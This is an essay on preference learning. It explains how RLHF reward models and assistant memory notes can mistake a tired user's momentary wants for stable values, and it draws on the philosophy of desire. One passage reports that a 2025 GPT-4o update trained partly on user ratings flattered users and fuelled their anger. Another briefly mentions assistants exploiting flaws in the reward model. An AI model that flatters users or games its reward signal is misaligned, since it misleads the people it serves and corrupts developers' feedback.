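# Separating Momentary Wants from Stable Values in Preference Learning

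## How choices become reward models and stored user profiles

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from what they chose, rated or asked for. This evidence is usually called preference data. Developers of AI assistants use it to train models that millions of people share, and also to fit an assistant to one person.

When people produce preference data, they are in some internal state, a temporary condition such as hunger, fatigue or anger that changes what they want. A momentary want comes from such a state and fades when it passes. A stable value is something a person cares about across many internal states and endorses on reflection. A click or a remark can come from either, and the two usually look alike in the data.

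Suppose Ruth is taking an evening course in statistics. She enrolled because she has wanted to understand the subject for years. At twenty to midnight, after a full day's work, she asks an AI assistant what a p-value is. The app shows her two answers side by side and asks which she prefers. Answer A gives the definition in three sentences. Answer B takes a page to work through a series of coin tosses and explain why a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. Ruth clicks on A. Then she types "short answers, please" and asks two more questions.

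Ruth made no mistake, since a page of coin tosses would not have helped her at that hour. But her click can join the data used to train the next version of the assistant for everyone, and her typed request can become a note that the assistant consults whenever she comes back.

### From a click to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward is the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for how good an explanation of p-values is, so developers estimate the reward from human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method stage by stage. An early and unusually well documented example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language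 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, called labelers. The labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Next, the labelers ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score.

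The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))).

Suppose the reward model gives Ruth's short answer a score of 1.5 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of every 100 such choices will go to the short answer. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Lambert's *Lecture 2* points out that only differences between scores matter, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

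Training uses the same formula to work out unknown scores from known choices. The training algorithm adjusts the scores until the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made. If the reward model had started with the scores reversed, 0.5 for the short answer and 1.5 for the long, it would have given Ruth's click a probability of only 27 per cent. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, here 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the model had given it 73 per cent. To reduce the penalty, the algorithm raises the score of the short answer relative to the long one. Because the reward model is a neural network that doesn't store a separate score for each answer, this adjustment also changes its scores for short answers to other questions.

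In the last stage, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for diverging from its earlier version limits how far the assistant can exploit flaws in the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage. The reward model scored the answers in place of the labelers, so whatever it had learned from their choices now applied to questions they had never seen.

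Ruth is a customer, not a hired labeller, but her click may still be used as preference data. Many applications now collect users' preferences through side-by-side choices like hers or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert's *Preference Data* notes that some developers train on the results while others use them only to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The updated model flattered people and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows that a rating someone gives in passing can help shape the model everyone uses. But OpenAI suspected several changes acting together,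 so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, and it is not evidence about tired users in particular.

The reward model receives only a prompt, the answer the labeler chose and the answer the labeler rejected. Some developers have asked labelers to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that they reduced the rating to a binary signal before training. Ouyang and colleagues also collected twelve items of information about each answer, including its overall quality, invented facts, violent content and whether it expresses a moral judgement. None of these items describes the labeler, so they don't show whether the labeler was fresh or in the seventh hour of a shift.

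Researchers knew that human judges are inconsistent and partly accounted for it. The Bradley-Terry formula yields probabilities, so it allows for a person who picks A on one occasion and B on the next. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers completely at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent. Both methods treat inconsistency as random noise. But fatigue tends to push a person's choices in one direction, and leaving it out of the reward model can make that push look like a general taste.

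### From a request to a stored note

The typed request affects later answers by a shorter path that involves no training. In an assistant with memory, a model step called the memory writer turns a conversation into stored notes. From Ruth's evening it might produce "prefers short answers". A later step, the memory reader, acts on the notes, typically by putting them in front of the model together with the user's new question. When Ruth sits down on Saturday morning, rested and with two free hours, and asks what a confidence interval is, she gets a three-sentence answer.

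The note is a fairly accurate record of what Ruth typed, but the word "prefers" turns "short answers, please", a request about that conversation, into a description of her. The note also leaves out the time and her tiredness, which she never mentioned.

Ruth's one tired click hardly affects a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, although such clicks add up if a great many people make them. A stored note, however, can let a single remark govern every later conversation with the person who made it. The note is also easier to correct, because Ruth can ask for more detail or, where the product allows it, delete the note, whereas she has no practical way to remove her click from a trained model. Public evidence on how memory and training interact is scarce. OpenAI said that user memory had made the flattery in its 2025 episode worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a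 broad effect.

### The assumption behind both

Training on Ruth's click and storing her request are worthwhile only if her choices reveal preferences that last beyond the moment of choosing. Otherwise, what she did at midnight would not help predict what she will want on Saturday, let alone what other people want.

Technical work seldom argues for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the common approach as assuming that the human has a utility function, a single scale of how good each outcome is, which can serve as the reward. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) separate the field's explicit premises from its "presumptions", which practitioners rely on without stating them. One presumption they list, and doubt, is that preferences can shift with time and context without making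 reward functions a less effective target. One of their examples is a labeler whose preferences shift while judging many answers in a row, even though the training procedure treats each judgement as independent.

Inferring preferences from choices is older than machine learning. Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states, which was the origin of revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest form: a person counts as ranking X at least as high as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Most economists never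 gave up the mental side of preference, but they kept the technique of inferring rankings from choices.

The technique works only if the choices are consistent, and the best-known test of that is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y from another set that also contains X. Suppose Ruth, who chose the short answer at midnight, sees the same two answers on Saturday morning and picks the long one. She has violated the axiom, although nothing about her behaviour is confused. The axiom takes account of which options were on offer, but not of when she chose or what condition she was in. An economist could remove the violation by treating "a short answer while tired" and "a short answer while rested" as different options. But the midnight choice then carries no information about Saturday unless some further premise connects the two.

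In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), the Austrian-school economist Murray Rothbard accused revealed-preference theorists of confusing consistency with constancy. Consistency means that a person's rankings at a given time don't contradict each other, so if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. Constancy means that she keeps the same ranking over time. Rothbard argued that it isn't irrational for a ranking to change, and that an action reveals only part of the ranking a person has when she acts. He concluded that no valid theory can rest on constancy.

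The distinction is right and fits Ruth exactly. The conclusion is harder to accept for anyone who has to build an assistant, because a system that learned from each choice only what the person wanted at that instant could never use the past to answer a new question. The system has to assume some constancy, and the useful dispute is over which wants to treat as constant and to what degree.

Machine learning had strong practical reasons to learn from people's choices and to treat the preferences behind them as stable. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. Each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip, which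 the researchers had no obvious way to specify by hand. Once they had a reward function, they could train on it with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm. The method is simplest if each answer has one score, because a developer can then pool labels from different people and days into a single fixed target. If the score also depended on the labeler's state, someone would have to record that state, gather comparisons in many different states, and decide which states the assistant should serve.

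A theorem also seemed to justify using a single score. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), one utility function can represent them. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that RLHF meets essentially none of these conditions, and the first reason he lists is that preferences drift during and after labeling. Drift is a separate problem from the others. Ruth could satisfy all four conditions at midnight and again on Saturday, with a different ranking each time. The theorem would then provide a utility function for each occasion, but no way to derive one from the other.

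A developer who looks at Ruth's data sees a prompt, two answers, a click and a typed request, but no record of her internal state. The developer wants to know how much she wants brevity and how much she wants to understand statistics, both on tired nights and on free mornings. The general question is what one can infer about what a person wants across internal states from choices made in states that weren't recorded.

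## Occurrent and standing desires

Philosophers of mind call a desire occurrent if it is active in a person now, and standing if the person has it even while it is inactive. Ruth still wants to understand statistics when she is asleep, so that desire is standing, but her wish for short answers has probably gone by then. This distinction differs from the one between momentary wants and stable values, because values are active some of the time and people have standing desires for things they don't value at all. A developer who discounted whichever desires were active when people chose could therefore discount some of their values too.

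An influential version of the distinction comes from Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), which explains actions as effects of wants and beliefs. For Goldman, an occurrent want is something going on in a person's consciousness, and a standing want is a lasting disposition to have occurrent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines occurrent desires more broadly, as those playing some role in the person's mind at the moment. In one of its examples, Ben wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them, but the desire only occasionally leads to a thought, a feeling or an action.

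Some philosophers deny that standing desires are desires at all. On their view, Ben merely has a disposition to produce desires. The encyclopedia replies that standing desires help explain what people notice and enjoy. When Nora sees an unfamiliar tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, it catches her attention and delights her because she already wanted to try new kinds of tea. Preference learning doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a system that predicts Nora's choices needs to learn about whatever lasting trait made her likely to react this way, whether or not it counts as a desire.

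### What makes a desire occurrent

Bartlett (2018) pointed out in *Occurrent states* that philosophers often appealed to the distinction but had never explained it in detail. He found that they relied on two accounts, one that occurrent states are conscious states and the other that they are manifestations of dispositions. He rejected both and proposed that occurrent states are active states.

The consciousness account has trouble with desires that affect behaviour unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose desire for a new inkstand makes her move clumsily and break the old one, with no effect on her thoughts or feelings. The desire was surely active, since it caused what she did. Philosophers who think that a desire consists of pleasure, or of something's seeming good, can insist that every occurrent desire is part of conscious life. On that view, though,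 tiredness could affect a person's choices without any occurrent desire for rest. Ruth may not have felt a wish for brevity when she clicked, because a page of text may simply have looked like too much.

On the disposition account, a standing desire is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and an occurrent desire is its manifestation, like the glass breaking. Ben's sudden longing for skates outside a shop would be a manifestation of his standing desire for them. But an occurrent desire can be a disposition too. Suppose Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. On the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Janet's craving is then a disposition, even though she feels it now, because she would go to the fridge if she thought there was a mango in it. So being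 a disposition can't be what makes a desire standing rather than occurrent.

Bartlett's own proposal avoids both problems, but "active" also needs explaining. He means that the state's own neural properties are changing. Activity could also be understood as the state's effects on other mental states and on behaviour, which is closer to the encyclopedia's test. These effects matter more for preference data, because a choice is one of them.

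A desire can have such effects even when the person acts on a different one. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast may be thinking longingly of bed the whole time. Ruth also had at least two active desires at midnight. She wanted to get through the answer quickly, and she wanted to understand statistics, or she wouldn't have been asking about p-values at that hour. Both desires helped cause her click, but only the desire to get through the answer quickly was passing.

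### Four cases

A smoker badly wants a cigarette after lunch but is asleep at three in the morning. A father worries about his daughter but an hour later is absorbed in a spreadsheet. The smoker would be glad to lose the habit, whereas the father would never wish to stop caring.

| Case | Occurrent or standing | Momentary want or stable value | Left after discarding occurrent desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
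| Smoker craving a cigarette | Occurrent | Momentary want | No |
| Same smoker, asleep | Standing | Disposition to have momentary wants | Yes |
| Father worrying about his daughter | Occurrent | Stable value | No |
| Same father, absorbed in a spreadsheet | Standing | Stable value | Yes |

A smoker's craving is a momentary want, which builds up as the nicotine wears off and goes away with a cigarette. The disposition behind the cravings may last for thirty years, even though the smoker feels no craving while asleep. A system that kept only people's lasting desires would therefore treat an addiction as one of the smoker's values.

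The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring, which the encyclopedia summarizes, applies to the father. On this account, caring about someone means being motivated to act for her welfare for its own sake, feeling good at the prospect of her doing well, paying attention to how she is doing, and feeling fear when she is in danger and relief when the danger passes. Most of these are dispositions, so the father still cares when he turns to his spreadsheet, and he will drop his work if the school calls. His worry an hour earlier was the same concern in its active form, so discarding it would remove evidence of one of his most stable values.

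The proposed filter would discard all preference data, which is an even more basic problem. It removes any data that come from an occurrent desire, and every desire that helps to cause a choice is occurrent because it is active in causing that choice.

Choices can also be a poor measure of how strong a value is. The encyclopedia describes a parent's desire for the welfare of a child, Cecilia. The parent may act on it more readily when in a good mood than when feeling low, when wide awake than when sleepy, and when the benefit will come now rather than in a month. The parent probably wants Cecilia to do well just as much when sleepy, but the desire influences action less effectively. Similarly, Ruth's wish to understand statistics may have been just as strong at midnight as on Saturday but had less influence on what she clicked.

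Not every theory of desire allows a desire to stay constant while its influence on action weakens. If a desire is only a disposition to act, and its strength is the strength of that disposition, then a weaker disposition is a weaker desire. According to the encyclopedia, a theory can treat the desire as constant if it defines desire by a set of tendencies to act, feel, think and attend, or by the role desire plays in learning from reward. A reward model trained on choices measures only the influence on choice, so its scores fall when a value has less influence on behaviour, even if the person cares about it as much as ever.

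### Wants that lapse when they fade

People want many of their urges fulfilled only for as long as they have them. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if, at moonrise, he still wants to. If he no longer wants to by then, he can ignore the earlier desire. Parfit explains that this condition is so common because people want many things in the expectation of satisfaction from getting them or distress from going without. Once the desire has gone, neither would follow, so the reason for wanting the thing has gone too.

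Richard Chappell's blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) suggests asking whether one's earlier self wanted to get something even if the desire for it had passed by then. Someone who wants an ice cream later, for example, doesn't want to get it if they no longer feel like it when the time comes. Chappell was discussing Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's view that such a desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated if its condition fails. They compare it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition isn't met.

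Thirst usually fits this description. A man asks for a glass of water, and his thirst passes before it arrives. If he doesn't drink it, he has lost nothing he wanted. His body may still need water, but then his reason to drink is his health, not his earlier thirst.

A desire can fade without being satisfied. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that in one ordinary sense an appetite is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as hunger does through eating. A pill that erased the hunger would end it without satisfying it. Shaw recalls Wittgenstein's joke against Bertrand Russell that if a punch in the stomach takes away my wish for an apple, then the punch was what I wanted all along. A developer would make the same mistake by counting a request as fulfilled because the user stopped making it.

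Urges end once they are fulfilled, but this alone doesn't distinguish them from values either. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list a common assumption about desire, that nobody can desire what they think is already the case. If so, a novelist's wish to finish her book ends when she finishes it, just as thirst ends with a drink. Parfit's question is about desires that end before they are fulfilled.

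Suppose a dying woman asks her son to keep her letters private, and he promises. If she believes that death will be the end of her, her wish, unlike thirst, can't depend on her still having it when the time comes. Parfit regards desires about what happens after one's death as the clearest examples of unconditional desires. He leaves open whether frustrating them can be bad for the dead person, because he finds both answers defensible. The son's wish to keep his promise is probably unconditional too, because when he made it he would have wanted to keep it even if he later stopped caring. But his case is a poor test of whether past desires matter, since the promise gives him a reason to keep the letters private whatever he wants.

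A wish to finish a novel may or may not depend on staying interested in it. Someone reading a thriller for pleasure loses nothing by putting it down when it bores her. Someone writing a novel may be more like the young Parfit, who between the ages of 7 and 24 wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. The desire left him, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. It is much harder to say whether his old desire still gave him any reason to write poems. A reader and a writer could both tell an assistant "I want to finish this novel", and the words alone wouldn't show whether the wish would lapse if they lost interest.

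Shaw distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not by whether they still give anyone a reason to act after they have ended. Defining the distinction by reasons keeps it from being empty, as it may look if every desire lasts only while the person has it. A past desire to swim at moonrise gives nobody a reason to arrange a swim. But if Alice wanted a David Bowie song played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though Alice no longer wants anything. This version of the distinction is more useful for an assistant with memory because it bears on whether a wish someone expressed last month should still count today.

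The test question needs some care, since Chappell warns against reading conditions into every desire. A person who wants tea only if there is sugar probably just wants tea with sugar, and if the sugar has run out, her desire is thwarted rather than cancelled. A good check is whether going without would be bad from the person's own point of view. A long answer on Saturday doesn't thwart Ruth's midnight request, because she made that request for an evening when she was tired, a condition the note "prefers short answers" leaves out.

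People may also not have thought about the condition when they formed the desire. In *Theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell reports the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that many children who want to be firemen when they grow up have an unconditional desire that they haven't thought through, because they assumed they would still want the job as adults. Chappell prefers to call the desire conditional, since that explains why those who grow up to become something else lose nothing. If Harman is right, asking people whether they would want something even if they stopped feeling like it can lead them to add a condition, as well as reveal one that was already there. That may not matter much for an assistant, since the answer is useful either way.

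Parfit's distinction also differs from the one between brief and lasting desires, because a short-lived desire isn't always a mere urge. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows the desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then. A donation he makes that evening might express a real concern for other people, even if he forgets her within a week.

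Even an unconditional desire does not always take priority. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he has paid into a fund to save Venice, and that his two strongest desires have been that the city survive and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If past desires counted equally with present and future ones, and long-held desires counted for more, it could be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never again want to pay. Parfit thinks this conclusion may count against the theory that leads to it. An assistant that held people to everything they once wanted unconditionally would face the same objection.

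### What one choice leaves out

Desires also differ in how often they become active, how long the underlying disposition lasts, and how strong each episode is. These features vary separately. A smoker's craving returns many times a day for decades. A wish to see one's old school might return faintly once a year for a lifetime. A sudden passion for chess can fill every evening for three weeks and never come back.

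A single choice does not show whether the desire behind it is occurrent or standing. Three people might each choose coffee over tea at four in the afternoon. One has had coffee at that hour every day for twenty years, another normally drinks tea but slept badly last night, and the third is trying coffee for the first time. All three leave the same record of choosing coffee over tea.

One choice of coffee over tea is very weak evidence of whether a person's preference was strong or moderate, even at that moment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose score for coffee is 3 points above her score for tea is only about 1.3 times as likely to pick coffee as someone with a gap of 1 point.

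A large set of comparisons gives more information about how strong someone's preferences are, but only if the comparisons all come from one coherent set of preferences. If the person made some of them on evenings when they were tired and others on mornings when they were free, the calculated strengths may be averages that don't match their preferences at either time.

Several records can come from a single occasion. Alston discusses an example from Goldman's theory of action, in which a person wants to take ten steps. One occurrent desire can cause the whole walk, without a new desire before each step. If Ruth rates three short answers highly in one evening, those ratings may all come from one bout of tiredness. If so, a system that treats them as three occasions will overestimate how often she wants brevity.

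The opposite error is to underrate desires that are rarely active. If Ben thinks about skates for ten minutes a day, his desire for them is active for about 1 per cent of his sixteen waking hours. A system that judged a desire's importance by how often it came up would rank the skates below most of what Ben eats, even if he would give up a month of snacks to have them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that, if preferences change over time, aligning an AI system to a snapshot of them can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments or values. This can happen even when those commitments stay the same. Ruth cared about statistics as much on Saturday as she had at midnight, but a snapshot from midnight is misleading because tiredness had more influence over her choices then.

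A developer could learn more by observing people on separate days, over many months, and when choosing one thing means giving up another. These observations would show how often a desire returns, how long the disposition lasts and how much the person will sacrifice for it, but not whether she values what she desires. A smoker who has bought a packet of cigarettes every day for thirty years, and gone without other things to afford it, would score highly on all three measures but might not value smoking.

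## What makes a want a value

Someone can buy a packet of cigarettes a day for thirty years without valuing smoking, which is a problem for the most obvious test of a value, whether the want lasts. Philosophers have suggested other tests, mostly in work on free will or well-being, but each fails in some cases. The choice of test matters in practice because a system that kept Ruth's longest-held wants would treat her differently from one that kept the wants she approves of.

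### Lasting for years and surviving a change of mood

A good argument for treating persistent wants as values is that people tend to identify with wants they have had for a long time and disown those that come and go quickly. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) compares an enraged driver's strong wish to shout at another motorist with a moderate wish, held for years, to finish writing a book. Hardly anyone thinks shouting would improve a person's life more than finishing the book.

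A want can last for decades without the person's approval. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who sees some good in sex but more in abstinence, this man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. A compulsion to wash one's hands can last a lifetime, just as love for one's children can, so persistence alone does not make a want a value.

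Testing for persistence also misclassifies new convictions. Watson points out that people often form values about courses of action they had never wanted before. Suppose Marta, who has eaten meat for forty years, visits a slaughterhouse and comes away convinced that she has been doing something wrong. The next day, a persistence test would favor her forty-year-old taste for bacon over her day-old conviction. If the test required a value to last ten years, it would misclassify her conviction until then.

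A better and much quicker test is whether the want stays constant across internal states. A person should have it whether she is hungry or fed, tired or rested. Most people go through all of these states in a week. If the want is present in every one, no single state can be producing it.

Some compulsions are as constant as values. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Presumably he would do it in any mood, but it would still be odd to say that he values having radios on.

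The test can also reject too much. Few people want another meal right after dinner, but many think good meals are part of a good life. Watson observes that people value eating when food appeals to them, and that they would feel they had lost something if capsules fed them and they were never hungry again. They can think this even when they are full, so the valuing has to stay constant, but the desire can come and go.

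### Wanting to want it

The unwilling smoker and the man with the radios both act on desires that they either don't want to act on or have no view about. Harry Frankfurt built a theory on such cases in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug to understand them better, but doesn't want to take it.

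Frankfurt is mainly interested in a stronger attitude, the second-order volition, which a person has when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. He describes two addicts who both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. By taking sides, the unwilling addict makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can say without contradiction that he takes the drug against his will.

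Frankfurt was writing about free will and what it is to be a person, but his idea applies easily to values. It explains why a craving that has lasted thirty years may still not be one of the smoker's values. The same craving might be a value for someone else, such as Frankfurt's willing addict, whom Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay describe as delighted by his condition.

Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a man's desire to smoke conflicts with his desire to abstain, adding a desire about which should win gives him three desires, and he may not care about the new one either. A third-order desire raises the same problem. Frankfurt had foreseen this objection and answered that a person can commit himself so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson called that arbitrary. Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive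 commitment was "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

The objection matters because second-order desires can come from sources a person doesn't respect. A woman from a puritan family might wish she had no sexual desires, even though she has thought about it and sees nothing wrong with sex. This second-order wish is left over from her upbringing, and her own judgement supports the first-order desire.

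### Judging it good

Watson proposes that valuing something is partly a matter of judging it good. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to do this even though he sees no value in it at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

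Watson's account describes deliberation better than Frankfurt's does, because people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is worth taking and seldom ask which of their desires they want to act on. It also explains why values are hard to infer from behaviour. For Watson, valuing differs from merely desiring in where the want comes from and what role it plays among the person's other ends. The object of the want can be the same in both cases, as when someone wants to eat because she is hungry or because she wants to be well nourished.

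However, judging something good isn't enough for valuing it. Daniel thinks that rowing for one's country and living as a monk are both good ways to spend a life, but he has never done anything about either. Watson holds that something isn't one of a person's values if it never inclines her to act, even in the right circumstances. This doesn't exclude rowing for Daniel, who feels an occasional twinge when he walks past a boathouse, yet that twinge hardly seems enough to make rowing one of his values.

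Judgements also shift with a person's state. Watson notes that some desires "color" what a person seems to think good, but only while they last, and that drink can do the same. This is why he specifies that the judgement be made in a cool moment. But calm is a state too, and some people endorse a thing only when they are calm. Suppose that on quiet Sunday walks Omar concludes that his career matters little and he ought to spend his evenings with his ageing parents. From Monday to Saturday, whether he is tired, excited or irritable, he sincerely thinks his career matters more. By Watson's test, Omar's real values are the ones he expresses on Sunday.

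It isn't obvious that a person's calm judgement should take priority. A comfortable person may care about a neighbour's eviction only when she is angry, and she may be right to think that anger made her pay attention. A fairer procedure is to ask which judgement the person defers to while in other states. An angry man who says "I'll see this differently tomorrow, and I'll be right" accepts the authority of his calm judgement while he is still angry. Omar doesn't defer to his Sunday judgement on weekdays, so there is much less reason to think that it represents what he values.

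### Treating it as a reason

Michael Bratman starts from how people plan, and holds that to value something is to have a policy of giving it weight as a reason in one's decisions. A student might judge that medicine and music would both be good careers, with neither better than the other, and choose medicine. Her future patients' needs then count as a reason when she decides how to spend her time, and the demands of the piano no longer do, although she thinks as well of music as ever. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes how plans settle practical questions and exclude some ways of carrying them out. A policy can do this for a value over many years. Bratman's view would explain why Daniel doesn't value rowing, since he has no policy of giving it any weight.

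Policies can exclude desires as well. A review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a person whose policy is not to treat his desire for revenge as a reason, though he may still feel it. Bratman wants such a policy to guide the person even when he isn't reflecting, since nobody can examine every motive before acting. The reviewer could not see exactly how this would work.

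People can also keep following a policy after they stop holding the value behind it. A man who grew up poor decides at 25 to base every career decision on salary. At 45 he still does, although he has plenty of money and would say, if asked, that it no longer matters to him.

Temptation is a harder case. Suppose a woman's policy is to stop at one glass of wine, but at dinner she sincerely ranks a second glass above stopping. Bratman (2005) considers two ways of defending such a policy. One appeals to the importance of keeping one's intentions stable. The other depends on which attitudes make up the person's own point of view, which is again the question of what makes a want a value.

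### Attraction, strength and duration

Theories of well-being address the slightly different question of which fulfilled desires make a person's life go better. They are useful here because they have had to account for brief, strong wants.

Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it, for whatever reason. In the other sense, a person is genuinely attracted to the thing and looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. He imagines that you and a friend have one slice of pizza left. You want it badly, but you say you couldn't eat another thing so that your friend can have it. You go on craving it all evening but never regret your choice. You most wanted your friend to have the slice in the behavioural sense, because you freely chose that, even though you were attracted to having it yourself. Heathwood argues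 that only desire in the attraction sense bears on well-being, which explains how giving up the slice could make you worse off.

Preference data record desire in the behavioural sense, since the strength of such a desire depends on what the person would choose, as Heathwood notes. Ruth's click on the short answer doesn't show whether the answer appealed to her or just looked like less work.

Attraction doesn't distinguish values from other wants. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings. Cigarettes attract him and not smoking holds no appeal, so on Heathwood's theory the month is a bad one, even if it benefits him later. That is a plausible account of his month but a poor guide to his values, because a system that learned only what attracts him would keep the craving and drop the resolution to quit. A system also can't assume that values lack attraction,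 since people can be thrilled when their candidate wins an election.

In Mariqueo-Russell's stability-adjusted theory, how much someone benefits from a fulfilled desire depends on the desire's average strength over its lifetime, magnified by how long the person has held it. He rejects the view that the benefit is proportional to the desire's strength at the moment of fulfilment. On that view, if an author's wish to finish her book dipped just before she wrote the last word, finishing it would do her much less good than if she had finished minutes earlier.

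Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the driver's wish to shout has an average strength of 9 and lasts five minutes, while the wish to finish the book has an average strength of 4 and lasts three years. Multiplying strength by minutes gives 45 for shouting and about 6.3 million for the book, so the book counts about 140,000 times as much. Mariqueo-Russell sees that this would make brief desires almost worthless, so he suggests that each further unit of time should add less than the one before, and perhaps eventually nothing.

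He doesn't say how fast, and the answer depends heavily on the rate. If the weight for time is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of minutes, the scores are about 23 and 82, and the book counts for three and a half times as much as shouting. If the same formula uses days, the book counts for about 900 times as much. If the curve flattened within a few minutes, shouting would rank first.

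The theory handles urgent needs better than one might expect. A woman with a kidney stone wants morphine more than she has ever wanted anything, and two hours later she doesn't want it at all. That desire is too brief to count for much. But Mariqueo-Russell points out that unquenched thirst also frustrates the desire to be free from discomfort, and the woman has presumably had a strong desire of that kind all her life. This reply doesn't work for a brief want with no lasting desire behind it. If Marta died a week after her visit to the slaughterhouse, her refusal to eat meat would count for very little, however deeply she meant it.

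The theory isn't meant to separate values from compulsions. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that fulfilling an addictive desire does a person some good, though the damage to her health, finances and relationships normally outweighs it. He compares his view with Jason Raibley's, which holds that well-being depends mainly on realizing one's values, and that valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it that one stably identifies with. One of Mariqueo-Russell's objections is that babies and many animals can't value anything in this sense, although their lives can plainly go well or badly. This is a real problem for a theory that bases well-being on values alone, but not for a definition of values, which can leave room for other things to matter.

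### Layers, and values that interaction creates

All these tests assume that the value is already there. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran question this. They first divide preferences into four layers:

- Short-term wants are for comfort, pleasure or relief, such as Ruth's wish to get through the answer and go to bed.
- Instrumental goals concern the means to some outcome, such as passing the course.
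- Identity covers long-term commitments and standards, which for Ruth might include being someone who can judge evidence for herself.
- Values are abstract concerns that people share across cultures, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

The layers can conflict, and a single score for each answer doesn't show this. But the layers sort preferences by how abstract and long-term they are, not by whether the person endorses them. Someone may pursue achievement all her life and wish she could stop. A father's care for his daughter is far more specific than "benevolence", but few values are more stable.

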